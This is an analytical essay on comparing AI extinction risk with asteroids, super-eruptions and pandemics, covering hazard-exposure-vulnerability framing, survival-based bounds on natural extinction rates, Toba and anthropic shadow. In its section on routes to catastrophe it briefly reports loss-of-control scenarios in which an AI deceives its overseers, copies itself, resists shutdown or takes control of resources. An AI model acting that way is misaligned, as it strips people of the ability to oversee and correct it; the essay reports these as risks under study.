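# Comparing AI risk with natural catastrophes: which arguments hold and which mislead

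## What are these comparisons, and what are they meant to prove?

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare them with asteroid strikes, volcanic super-eruptions and pandemics, sometimes to argue that AI deserves serious attention and sometimes to argue that the danger is small. The best-known comparison is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems. The Center, a non-profit, wanted to open up discussion of AI's most severe risks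 and to show experts who worried about them how many colleagues did too.

Nuclear war is entirely human-made, while a pandemic usually begins as a natural hazard. A natural hazard is a process that can do harm and that people do not cause, such as an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a naturally emerging disease.

The argument reached a far larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. To explain the public's alarm, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* argued that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and that passengers would not stay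 calm if Boeing's head of safety mentioned a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. Comparing AI with a product, unlike comparing it with a natural catastrophe, suggests that people built it and could have kept it out of use.

### What the comparisons are for

Someone who compares AI to another danger may be trying to prove that the risk from AI is large or small (rate), that it deserves priority (stakes), that action is needed now (urgency), or that a known kind of response would work (method). People switch between these claims, often within a paragraph.

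Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, compares the likelihood of different catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as calling an AI doomsday "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The JLW Newsletter (2026) attributes to him, at second hand, a version with an asteroid in place of the nuclear war. Coxon ranked the dangers the other way, writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Supporting either claim requires a probability for each danger being compared, or at least a defensible ranking.

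The 2023 statement is about how much is at stake. It gives no probability, and people could sign it without having one in mind. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed it, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Yet the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the heading "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Many readers will take that as a claim about how likely extinction is, which the signatories had not made.

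An argument from stakes depends on a large possible loss and an achievable reduction in its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) relays the views of Jacob Tsimerman, a colleague who left mathematical research for AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, which is 0.1% of a world population of over eight billion. The arithmetic would be the same for extinction by an asteroid strike. In a text published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, arrived at a much larger loss by also counting people who would never be born. Roughly 100 billion humans have lived so far, and trillions more might live in the future. The weak point in these arguments is the 0.1%, because the size of a loss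 is no evidence that anyone can reduce its probability by that much.

The comparisons are also used to argue that AI risk is urgent, which is a separate claim from its size because a large risk may be a long way off. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued in the press release that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* likened a proposal for an optional pause in AI development to a cry from a committee room as the Chicxulub asteroid, which ended the age of the dinosaurs, approaches Mexico. The physicist Max Tegmark based a whole essay on a similar image.

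Sceptics use comparisons too. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk from AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The commentary argued for patience on the grounds that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at even a technician's level. By September 2026 Axios was reporting "breathtaking leaps" in AI's ability to speed up AI research, and the Mars comparison had lost that support. Comparisons about urgency go out of date faster than others because they depend on how far off the danger is.

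Both camps have quoted the 2023 sentence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Its *The Problem* (2024) quotes the sentence while calling for a rapid policy response. Brookings quoted it while advising policymakers to spend most of their time on other AI harms.

Hendrycks pointed out that the world "has successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and asked for the same level of effort on AI. A level of effort is vaguer than a method, and the precedent leaves open whether treaties, inspections or something else would carry over. Asteroid defense offers a more definite success. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and changed its course. ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat* opens with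 that test and then asks what follows if the threat is closer to *Terminator* than to *Deep Impact*.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

UNISDR, the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability in its *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*. The hazard is the harmful process or event. Exposure is the people, buildings and other assets in its way. Vulnerability is how badly a society suffers from a hazard of a given size, and it depends on physical, social, economic and environmental factors (PreventionWeb, *Understanding disaster risk*).

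Take an invented town on a flood plain. The river has a 1-in-100 chance of flooding in any year, 10,000 people live within its reach, and a flood kills 1 in 200 of them. The expected toll is

0.01 × 10,000 × 0.005 = 0.5 deaths a year.

If the town raises its houses so that a flood kills only 1 in 2,000 residents, the toll falls to 0.05, though the river floods as often as before. If half the residents move uphill, the toll halves. People can also increase the toll. PreventionWeb's examples are chemical plants built in flood plains and houses built on the slopes of active volcanoes.

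Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applied the same formula, R = H × E × V, to AI and found the hazard hard to identify. He argued that if somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and if a rogue system sets off nuclear weapons, it is the weapons. He thought people who fear these outcomes should therefore campaign on epidemiology and disarmament, and he finds it odd that they mostly campaign on AI. He added that if such a virus is feasible, somebody might well make it without AI, only later.

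This is a fair correction to loose talk, and it works best where a person is using AI as a tool, since a vaccine does not depend on who designed the pathogen. But a delay is useful if people use it to prepare, and a tool that lets many more people attempt an attack increases the hazard. Benthall's split is a weaker reply to a fear that Hinton voiced on the BBC the same day, that AI would come to dominate humanity on its own account, because in that case the AI is the hazard. The three factors may also no longer be independent, since an attacker, human or machine, can look for whatever the defenders left weak, whereas a river floods just as often after people raise their houses.

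### Which catastrophe, and how it might come about

Extinction means the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become, so it would include a future in which people live on but never again decide anything important. "Global catastrophe" is a looser term for serious damage to human well-being worldwide, including disasters from which people recover. Even enormous losses can fall far short of extinction. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe and a tenth of all people then alive, but the survivors' descendants rebuilt.

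Public estimates differ in which of these outcomes they cover. Hubinger's figure was for extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include much more than extinction. Axios noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

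Estimates can differ greatly depending on which outcome is meant. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) used historical parallels to set starting probabilities for what might follow from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board. Its estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for AI control of the resources that humans now hold. It placed existential risk somewhere between the two. Asteroids and eruptions do their damage mostly by killing people, directly or through famine, so people who compare AI with them tend to think about extinction and overlook the other outcomes.

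Writers on AI risk most often describe four routes to catastrophe. One is misuse, in which people turn AI into a weapon or use it to make one. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that the list Hendrycks gave reporters in 2023 included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Another is accident, in which nobody intends harm but a system with too much power and too little supervision causes it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligent AI. He still worries, as Benthall reports, about "dangerously equipped unsupervised" agents that people leave to work on long tasks.

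Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Axios describes a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. Humans can also lose influence gradually, without any such event, as people in firms and governments hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five others, who worry about some of the conditions for this gradual loss, namely concentrated power and governments with too little time to make policy. A natural pandemic is a plausible stand-in for a biological attack, but it is hard to think of any natural hazard that resembles a gradual loss of human influence.

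### Three tests

Whether a comparison between AI risk and a natural catastrophe helps depends on which property of the catastrophe the argument applies to AI. Readers can catch most misleading comparisons by asking whether the same kind of process produces both dangers, whether the same kind of evidence is available for both, and whether the same kind of response would work for both.

An asteroid follows its orbit without human involvement, whereas companies build AI and could build it differently or stop. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to a story that makes technical advance "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature", and says he disputes this framing more than anyone's numbers. A speaker who describes AI as hurtling towards Earth has adopted the framing, perhaps without noticing. But the difference in process can also make AI look more dangerous. Freitas-Groff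 observes that AGI would act as an agent, and so would probably do more damage than a threat that works by accident.

The evidence test depends on the choice of a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The choice is easy for asteroid strikes, because astronomers can count craters and track objects. For AI, Freitas-Groff tried several classes. Alleged extinction threats such as asteroids, supernovae and bioterrorism gave a weighted average of about 0.005% over fifty years. The fate of existing species when a much more capable one appeared gave about 6.7%, more than a thousand times as much. Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side puts forward the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes fit better than others, and that comparing them at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach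 a high or low figure.

The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* also argues that epidemiologists agree that a pandemic could happen and astrophysicists agree about asteroids, while AI researchers remain split after a decade of debate. Agreement is not itself evidence, and astronomers agree largely because they have something they can count.

The incentives to respond also differ between asteroids and AI. Nobody makes money from an asteroid on a collision course, and the country that deflects it loses nothing to its rivals. But the capabilities that make AI valuable also make it harder to contain, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), and a slowdown by American companies might give China an advantage.

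A comparison can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose somebody uses AI to design a contagious virus, and we compare the outbreak with natural influenza. Early detection, isolation and vaccines would help against both, so a health minister could reasonably borrow the influenza plan. But an insurer couldn't use the frequency of influenza outbreaks to estimate the risk, because how often new strains jump from animals to people is not evidence of how often a person will try to release one.

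Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI would hit people "like an asteroid", but Fortune (2023) reported the remark without indicating what the comparison was meant to show. Such a comparison is neither true nor false until the speaker states its purpose. If Musk meant that both could kill everyone, the comparison holds, because the loss would be equally great. If he meant that the two are about equally likely, he lacked the evidence. If he meant that AI is coming whatever anyone does, he was wrong about how AI develops. If he meant that AI could be handled with something like NASA's deflection test, he was wrong about the response.

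## What does humanity's survival so far show about natural extinction risk?

Comparing AI with nature as a threat to human survival requires an estimate of the natural risk. Humans have never gone extinct, so the estimate can't come from counting past cases. Adding up the estimated risk from each natural hazard would give only a rough figure, and it might omit hazards that nobody has discovered yet. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far instead. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and a species with a high yearly chance of extinction would probably not have lasted that long. The paper uses this fact to set an upper limit on the background rate, which is the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones.

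### From a survival time to a bound

Suppose that the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it m. (Fossils of many kinds of animal fit this assumption fairly well.) The chance of getting through one year is 1 − m, and the chance of getting through t years in a row is 1 − m multiplied by itself t times. When m is small, that is almost exactly

e^(−mt),

where e is a constant of about 2.718. At a rate of 1 in a million a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−0.2), or 82%. At 1 in 100,000 it is 14%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 2 in a billion. Since people are still here, a natural rate of 1 in 10,000 is very hard to believe.

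To decide where to draw the line, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, under which 200,000 years of survival would be almost certain. A rate's relative likelihood is how well it predicts the evidence compared with that baseline. If the relative likelihood is 0.1, our survival was about a tenth as probable under that rate as under the baseline. To find the rate, solve

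e^(−200,000m) = 0.1, so m = 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115,

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. That is about 1 in 87,000 a year. A relative likelihood of one in a million is a far harsher standard, which replaces 2.303 with 13.8 and gives about 1 in 14,000 a year. The authors hold the 1-in-87,000 bound with "modest confidence" and the 1-in-14,000 bound with "near certainty". At rates this low, multiplying by 100 gives the chance per century closely enough.

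| Start of the record | Length in years | Bound at a relative likelihood of 0.1 | Bound at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.1% a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% a century) |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.4%) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.2%) |
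| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 (0.01%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

A record ten times as long gives a bound ten times as low, so the choice of starting point matters a lot. The two-million-year record is the most generous choice, because it counts our lineage's survival through earlier human species. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) quotes only the figure of 1 in 870,000, which combines the longest record with the looser of the two standards.

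### Why a relative likelihood is not a probability

The relative likelihood of one in a million is how probable our survival would have been if the rate were 1 in 14,000. This is different from the probability that the rate is really that high, which also depends on a prior, meaning what the reader believed about the rate before looking at the record.

Take a reader who thinks that only two rates are possible, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in a million, and finds them equally plausible. Survival had a 10% chance under the higher rate and an 82% chance under the lower one. After taking the record into account, this reader should give the higher rate a probability of

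0.10 / (0.10 + 0.82) ≈ 11%.

A gloomier reader, who began 90% sure of the higher rate, ends up at

(0.9 × 0.10) / (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.82) ≈ 52%,

and so still thinks it slightly more likely than not. But if the higher rate is 1 in 14,000, the same gloomy reader ends up giving it a probability of about 1 in 90,000. The strict bound holds up against almost any starting opinion, while the looser one can give way to a strong enough prior.

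The prior still matters when we consider more than two possible rates. If we treat every possible rate as equally plausible in advance, the probability that the true rate exceeds 1 in 87,000 is 10%, which happens to equal the relative likelihood. If we instead give equal weight to every tenfold range, starting from 1 in 100 million, the probability is about 0.6%.

Each of these figures is an upper bound, which the true background rate is unlikely to exceed. The true rate may be hundreds of times lower. Humanity's survival cannot help distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100 million, because surviving 200,000 years would be close to certain under either. People who cite "1 in 14,000" as the yearly risk from nature are mistaking an upper bound for an estimate.

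### Checks against other species and past catastrophes

The bound is based on a single lineage, and we could not have calculated it if that lineage had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the resulting bias and found it small unless it was almost impossible for observers to exist early on. They also checked the bound against evidence that depends less on our own survival.

Mammals are the broadest comparison. The highest fossil estimate found for them is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Another fossil estimate, for mammals since the dinosaurs disappeared, is 0.4 per million years. Researchers who reconstruct family trees from molecular data get 0.02 for mammals and between 0.2 and 0.4 for primates, although critics dispute the method. All of these rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year.

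However, the highest fossil estimate is above 1 in 870,000. A lineage with that rate would have about a 3% chance of lasting two million years, so anyone who thinks humans are typical of the more extinction-prone mammals should not rely on the tightest bound. Some human traits suggest a lower risk. Humans live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and are extremely numerous, all of which protect a species. But they also have large bodies and long generations, which sometimes go with a higher risk.

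Other hominins (human species and their close relatives) offer fewer cases but are more like us. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species spans 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. If the extinction rate is constant, it equals 0.693 divided by the median lifespan, so those medians correspond to a risk of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year. Our own lineage probably drove some of these species to extinction, in which case the natural rate was lower.

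Five large mass extinctions have occurred in the past 541 million years, fewer than one per 100 million years. Including 13 lesser ones raises the frequency to about one every 30 million years, which is still hundreds of times below the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year.

The last check could have refuted the bound, which would be wrong if a hazard that reliably kills everyone struck more often than it allows. Asteroids at least 5 km across arrive about every 6 million years, dangerously close supernovae about every 100 million and gamma-ray bursts about every 170 million. Asteroids 1 km across arrive every 500,000 years, which is more often than the tightest bound would allow if each impact meant extinction, but some researchers doubt that an impact of that size would cause even a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about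 every 15 million years. Only super-eruptions looked frequent enough to challenge the bound.

### How often super-eruptions happen

A super-eruption is a volcanic eruption of magnitude 8 or more, which throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) estimated that one happens about every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list this figure next to an older one of 1.1 million years, which is about 65 times as long.

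The older figure of 1.1 million years is based on a catalogue that Mason and colleagues published in 2004, which lists 42 super-eruptions over the past 36 million years. That averages to about one every 860,000 years, and Rougier and colleagues read the catalogue as implying an interval of 45,000 to 714,000 years. The older figure therefore looks too long even for the evidence behind it, but a wide gap remains.

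Much of that gap probably comes from lost evidence. Over millions of years, erosion removes volcanic deposits and later rock buries or deforms them, so a very long catalogue misses many eruptions and makes them look rarer than they are. Rougier and colleagues instead started with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. For each size range, they kept only the period over which the record seemed complete, judging this by eye for all but the largest eruptions. They then fitted a smooth curve relating the size of eruptions to how often they occur (a magnitude-frequency relation), so that the many smaller eruptions helped them estimate the rate of the largest.

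The result depends heavily on that last step. The database held only four eruptions with magnitudes between 7.5 and 8.5, and the fitted curve implies that about eight more remain undiscovered, a number the paper itself describes as high. If super-eruptions have a different mechanism from smaller eruptions, the smaller ones are a poor guide to them.

Large eruptions leave sulphate in Antarctic ice, which offers a partial check. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) counted 75 deposits corresponding to eruptions of magnitude 7 or more, or one every 2,700 years. This suggests that such eruptions are rarer than Rougier and colleagues had estimated, at one every 1,200 years. However, a single ice core may miss some eruptions, and sulphate is only an approximate guide to magnitude. If super-eruptions are rarer by the same proportion,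 which is a guess, they occur about every 38,000 years. That is within the 2018 interval, and a recurrence time in the tens of thousands of years seems easier to defend than one near a million.

If super-eruptions recur every 17,000 years, their annual rate is slightly below the strictest bound on extinction risk, 1 in 14,000, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wrote that it breaks that bound. The rate is about five times the looser bound of 1 in 87,000, which can hold only if most super-eruptions leave human survivors.

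The two numbers together limit how deadly these eruptions can have been. Let q be the chance that a super-eruption kills everyone. The yearly rate of extinction from super-eruptions is then q/17,000, and it cannot be higher than the rate from all natural causes. To stay below 1 in 87,000,

q < 17,000 / 87,000 ≈ 20%.

With the two-million-year bound, the limit on q falls to about 2%. If super-eruptions came only every 1.1 million years, the same calculation would set no limit, because our species would have had little experience of them. Evidence that super-eruptions are common therefore suggests that each one is less deadly, at least for people who lived as our ancestors did.

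### What Toba did

The largest eruption our species has lived through is the best test of this. About 74,000 years ago, Toba, a volcano on Sumatra, threw out the equivalent of at least 2,800 cubic kilometres of solid rock, roughly a thousand times as much as Pinatubo did in 1991. Some researchers argued that its sulphur haze caused a "volcanic winter" that nearly drove humanity extinct, and they linked it to a supposed collapse in the human population at about that time.

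The newest evidence suggests that the Toba eruption had a limited impact in Africa, where most people lived. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. Each year the lake lays down a dark layer in the wetter months and a pale one in the main dry season. The pale layer is mostly diatoms, algae that bloom when cool, windy weather stirs nutrients up from below. Toba's ash forms a band 0.3 mm thick among these layers, so the researchers could follow what happened season by season.

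The first main dry season after the ashfall left a thick band of diatoms, which suggests that the surface had cooled and the water had mixed unusually deeply. The dark layer above it is thin and faint, probably because the rains were poor. By the third year the lake was returning to its usual pattern. Park and colleagues concluded that the drought lasted less than two years. Their best estimate was that the cooling was at most about 0.5°C. Within the same 450 years, the lake also went through comparable changes that Toba did not cause. Park and colleagues think the eruption is unlikely to have affected people in Africa much.

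This evidence comes from one lake, and the temperature is inferred from how deeply the water mixed. But other evidence agrees with it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological sites in South Africa where people did well before and after the eruption, and genetic studies in which most great apes show no population crash at that time. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reported continued human settlement far closer to the volcano.

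Some researchers still think Toba may have had a larger effect. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia*, published in March 2026, describes a gap in south-east Arabia's archaeological record between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and suggests that Toba may have wiped out the people there. A single eruption would not explain a 20,000-year gap well, and the paper cites models in which Arabia's climate was hostile at the time. It also relies on the older belief in a worldwide population crash. Still, a local extinction in Arabia would be compatible with the mud in Lake Chala, and Park and colleagues make an exception for places where the ash fell thickly, such as parts of India.

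A hazard can therefore occur frequently without often causing extinction. The volcanic events that do coincide with mass extinctions are of a different kind, called flood basalts, which are vast outpourings of lava that can continue for hundreds of thousands of years. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they probably contributed significantly to three of the five great mass extinctions, that they occur every 20 to 30 million years, and that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could end the human species.

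### Whether the danger has grown

These calculations assume that nature is no more dangerous to people now than it was to their ancestors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. The assumption is fairly safe for the hazards themselves, because asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are unlikely to have become much more common just as people began to study them. But people's exposure and vulnerability to these hazards have changed greatly. Humanity is now safer in some ways, because it numbers more than eight billion, is spread across every continent and can store food, but more vulnerable in others, because people depend on one another across great distances.

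If the rate has varied, the method limits only its average over the whole period. For example, if industrial society had made people more vulnerable to nature two centuries ago, only the 200 years since then would be evidence about the new rate. The formula would give an upper bound of 2.303/200, or about 1 in 87 a year, which is so high that it rules out almost no estimate anyone holds.

David Manheim made the best-known objection of this kind in 2018, about natural pandemics. For most of the past 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups. A disease could kill every member of one group and spread no further, and archaeologists would be unlikely to notice. Today the same disease could spread through air travel. People have also created more opportunities for animal infections to jump to them. Humanity's long survival is therefore compatible with a higher risk from natural disease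 now. Manheim argued that earlier analyses had treated the rarity of extreme pandemics in history as stronger evidence than it is.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Before contact, no disease could reach everyone because oceans separated the two populations, a protection that humanity no longer has.

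Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated the objection, citing Manheim, and replied that the bound still shows where any extra risk must come from. Suppose someone claims that natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. Human conditions must then have multiplied the original risk by at least 14 under the strict bound of 1 in 14,000, or by at least 870 under the tightest bound of 1 in 870,000. More generally, if the total risk is more than twice the bound, more than half of it must come from human conditions, because the natural part cannot exceed the bound.

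The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't answer Manheim's point that conditions have changed. It only shows how much they would need to have changed. A fourteenfold increase is not absurd when a disease that might once have died out in a single valley can now reach every continent within days. Extinction is still hard to believe because travel spreads a disease further without making it deadlier, and the disease would have to kill or sterilise nearly everyone, including people in remote communities. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic doing this by itself, though one might contribute to an extinction that also had other causes.

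Expert guesses are consistent with that judgement. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median estimates were a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 and a 0.05% chance that one would cause extinction. Toby Ord, who helped derive the survival bound, later put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at 0.01% over a century. These are opinions, and the hundredfold difference between the survey's two estimates is probably more informative than either estimate alone.

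Volcanoes raise the same issue. *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) argued that people have crowded essential infrastructure into places that ordinary eruptions can reach. In 2010, Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed European airspace and cost the world economy US$5 billion. Pinatubo's eruption was about 100 times larger but cost US$740 million in 2021 prices. Eyjafjallajökull did nearly seven times the financial damage because its ash drifted into busy airspace.

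They identified seven such "pinch points". One is northern Taiwan, where ash from the Tatun volcanoes could close the port and cut power to TSMC, the chipmaker that made over 90% of the world's most advanced chips when they wrote. Another is the Strait of Malacca, which carries about 40% of world trade. A third is the Luzon Strait, which has at least 17 submarine cables. An earthquake in 2006 set off landslides that cut nine cables there, and eleven ships needed 49 days to repair them. *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* (2025) has since covered the risk to cables specifically.

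Mani and colleagues show convincingly that the size of an eruption has become a poor guide to the damage it does. But their examples mostly involve financial losses, such as those from a week without flights, and don't threaten the species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a more worrying possibility, that a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Our ancestors survived many impacts of that size before nuclear weapons existed, so their survival is no evidence about this danger.

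### Collapse is a separate question

Even a perfect bound on extinction risk would leave out most of what people fear from a natural disaster. The survival record might look the same if disasters that would end modern farming, trade and government had struck every few thousand years throughout the Stone Age, because foragers could have lived through them. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a similar warning from Seth Baum, who objects that the survival estimate ignores how old natural threats might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation.

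The record of civilisation is much shorter. Farming societies go back about 10,000 years, and if we treat their survival in the same way, the bound on a worldwide collapse is about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century. That is twenty times weaker than the corresponding bound on extinction, and for many of those centuries societies were too isolated to collapse together. A collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent, and we cannot learn from fossils how often survivors would rebuild.

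Super-eruptions show that a natural catastrophe can be much more likely than human extinction. If one happens every 17,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is about 0.6%, five times the 0.1% bound on extinction from all natural causes. Even the smaller eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the climate and ruined crops across Europe. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional vulnerability published in August 2026, warns that ash from a super-eruption could cover whole continents, and stresses that the damage also depends on the volcano's location. Rougier and colleagues cite an earlier assessment that a worldwide system for monitoring volcanoes would be worth at least ten times its cost. That assessment used the older, lower estimate of how often super-eruptions happen, so the case for monitoring is now stronger, even if no eruption ever threatens the species.

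## Does it matter that only survivors can look back?

The survival bound starts from the fact that people are still here. Nobody could ever have observed the opposite, and some researchers think this spoils the evidence. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have left no geologists to find its traces, so every record that geologists study comes from a planet that escaped. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often the worst asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nearby supernovae happen. They used the title as a name for the past catastrophes that nobody could have discovered, but many writers use it for the bias itself.

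If this argument is right, nature may be much more dangerous than its record suggests, and we lose one reason to think AI is the larger threat. Some people also apply the argument to AI, and conclude that the absence of an AI catastrophe so far should not reassure us at all.

### The argument and its model

The argument starts from the premise that some catastrophes would leave nobody alive to study them. Anyone who studies their own planet's past will therefore find none of these, however common they are on planets in general. Dangerous events that life sometimes survives will also look rarer than they are, because a planet that has suffered many of them probably has no observers. Researchers estimate future risks from the frequency of past events, so their estimates come out too low, especially for the deadliest events.

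Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already turned this into a small model. Let P be the probability that a huge eruption happens in some stretch of the past, and Q the probability that humanity survives if it does. Given that we exist, the probability that the eruption happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which is never larger than P. He set P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, which gives 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11.

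If 500 of 1,000 planets like ours have an eruption, and inhabitants survive on only 50 of those, then 550 planets are still inhabited, including the 500 that had no eruption. Survivors would find an eruption in the past of 50 of these 550 planets, or 1 in 11. The true probability was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

This factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, and it grows quickly as events become deadlier. It is about 50 if only 1% of planets survive and infinite if none do, which is why Ćirković and colleagues wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

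In the model, looking back only as survivors distorts risk estimates much less for milder disasters. Ćirković had in mind an eruption like Toba's or slightly larger, and cited a speculative hypothesis that Toba cut the human population to about a thousand. But in a 2026 study of mud from Lake Chala, Park and colleagues concluded that the eruption probably had little effect on people in Africa. If such an eruption leaves survivors 95% of the time, the factor drops from 5.5 to 1.03.

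Direct evidence of the shadow is also thin. Ćirković and colleagues looked for it in data on impact craters. A reader who replotted the data in *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster* worried that the analysis depended on two data points, and found even less sign of a shadow than the original graph showed.

### What the Earth's age adds

One way around the problem is to study objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and we would probably be here to notice if one had. Other solar systems can help too. Ćirković pointed to the nearby star Tau Ceti, which seems to have around ten times as much comet and asteroid material as our system. Any planet like Earth there would probably be hit much more often.

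This does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere first. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the date of Earth's formation as evidence of how often it occurs.

Suppose events of this kind wipe out any given region of space once every T billion years on average. The chance that a region is still intact t billion years after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/T). If T is 1, a region is only about a sixtieth as likely to be intact at 9.1 billion years, when Earth formed, as at 5 billion, so almost all observers would live on planets that had formed early. If T is 10, a region is still about two-thirds as likely to be intact at the later date as at the earlier one, and a planet that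 formed as late as Earth would not be unusual.

Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. They ruled out values of T below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99% and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They rounded the last figure to an upper bound of one such event per billion years. Nobody knows how long life usually takes to produce observers, but that time cancels out of the calculation.

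The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the method fails for most of the catastrophes listed in the original paper. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so a late-forming planet is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as an early one, and its formation date is no evidence about the risk from asteroids. The method works only for catastrophes, such as vacuum decay, that would also have destroyed the region before the planet formed. The acknowledgments in the extended version of the original paper credit Kent, among others, with spotting loopholes, and its figure is based on vacuum decay alone.

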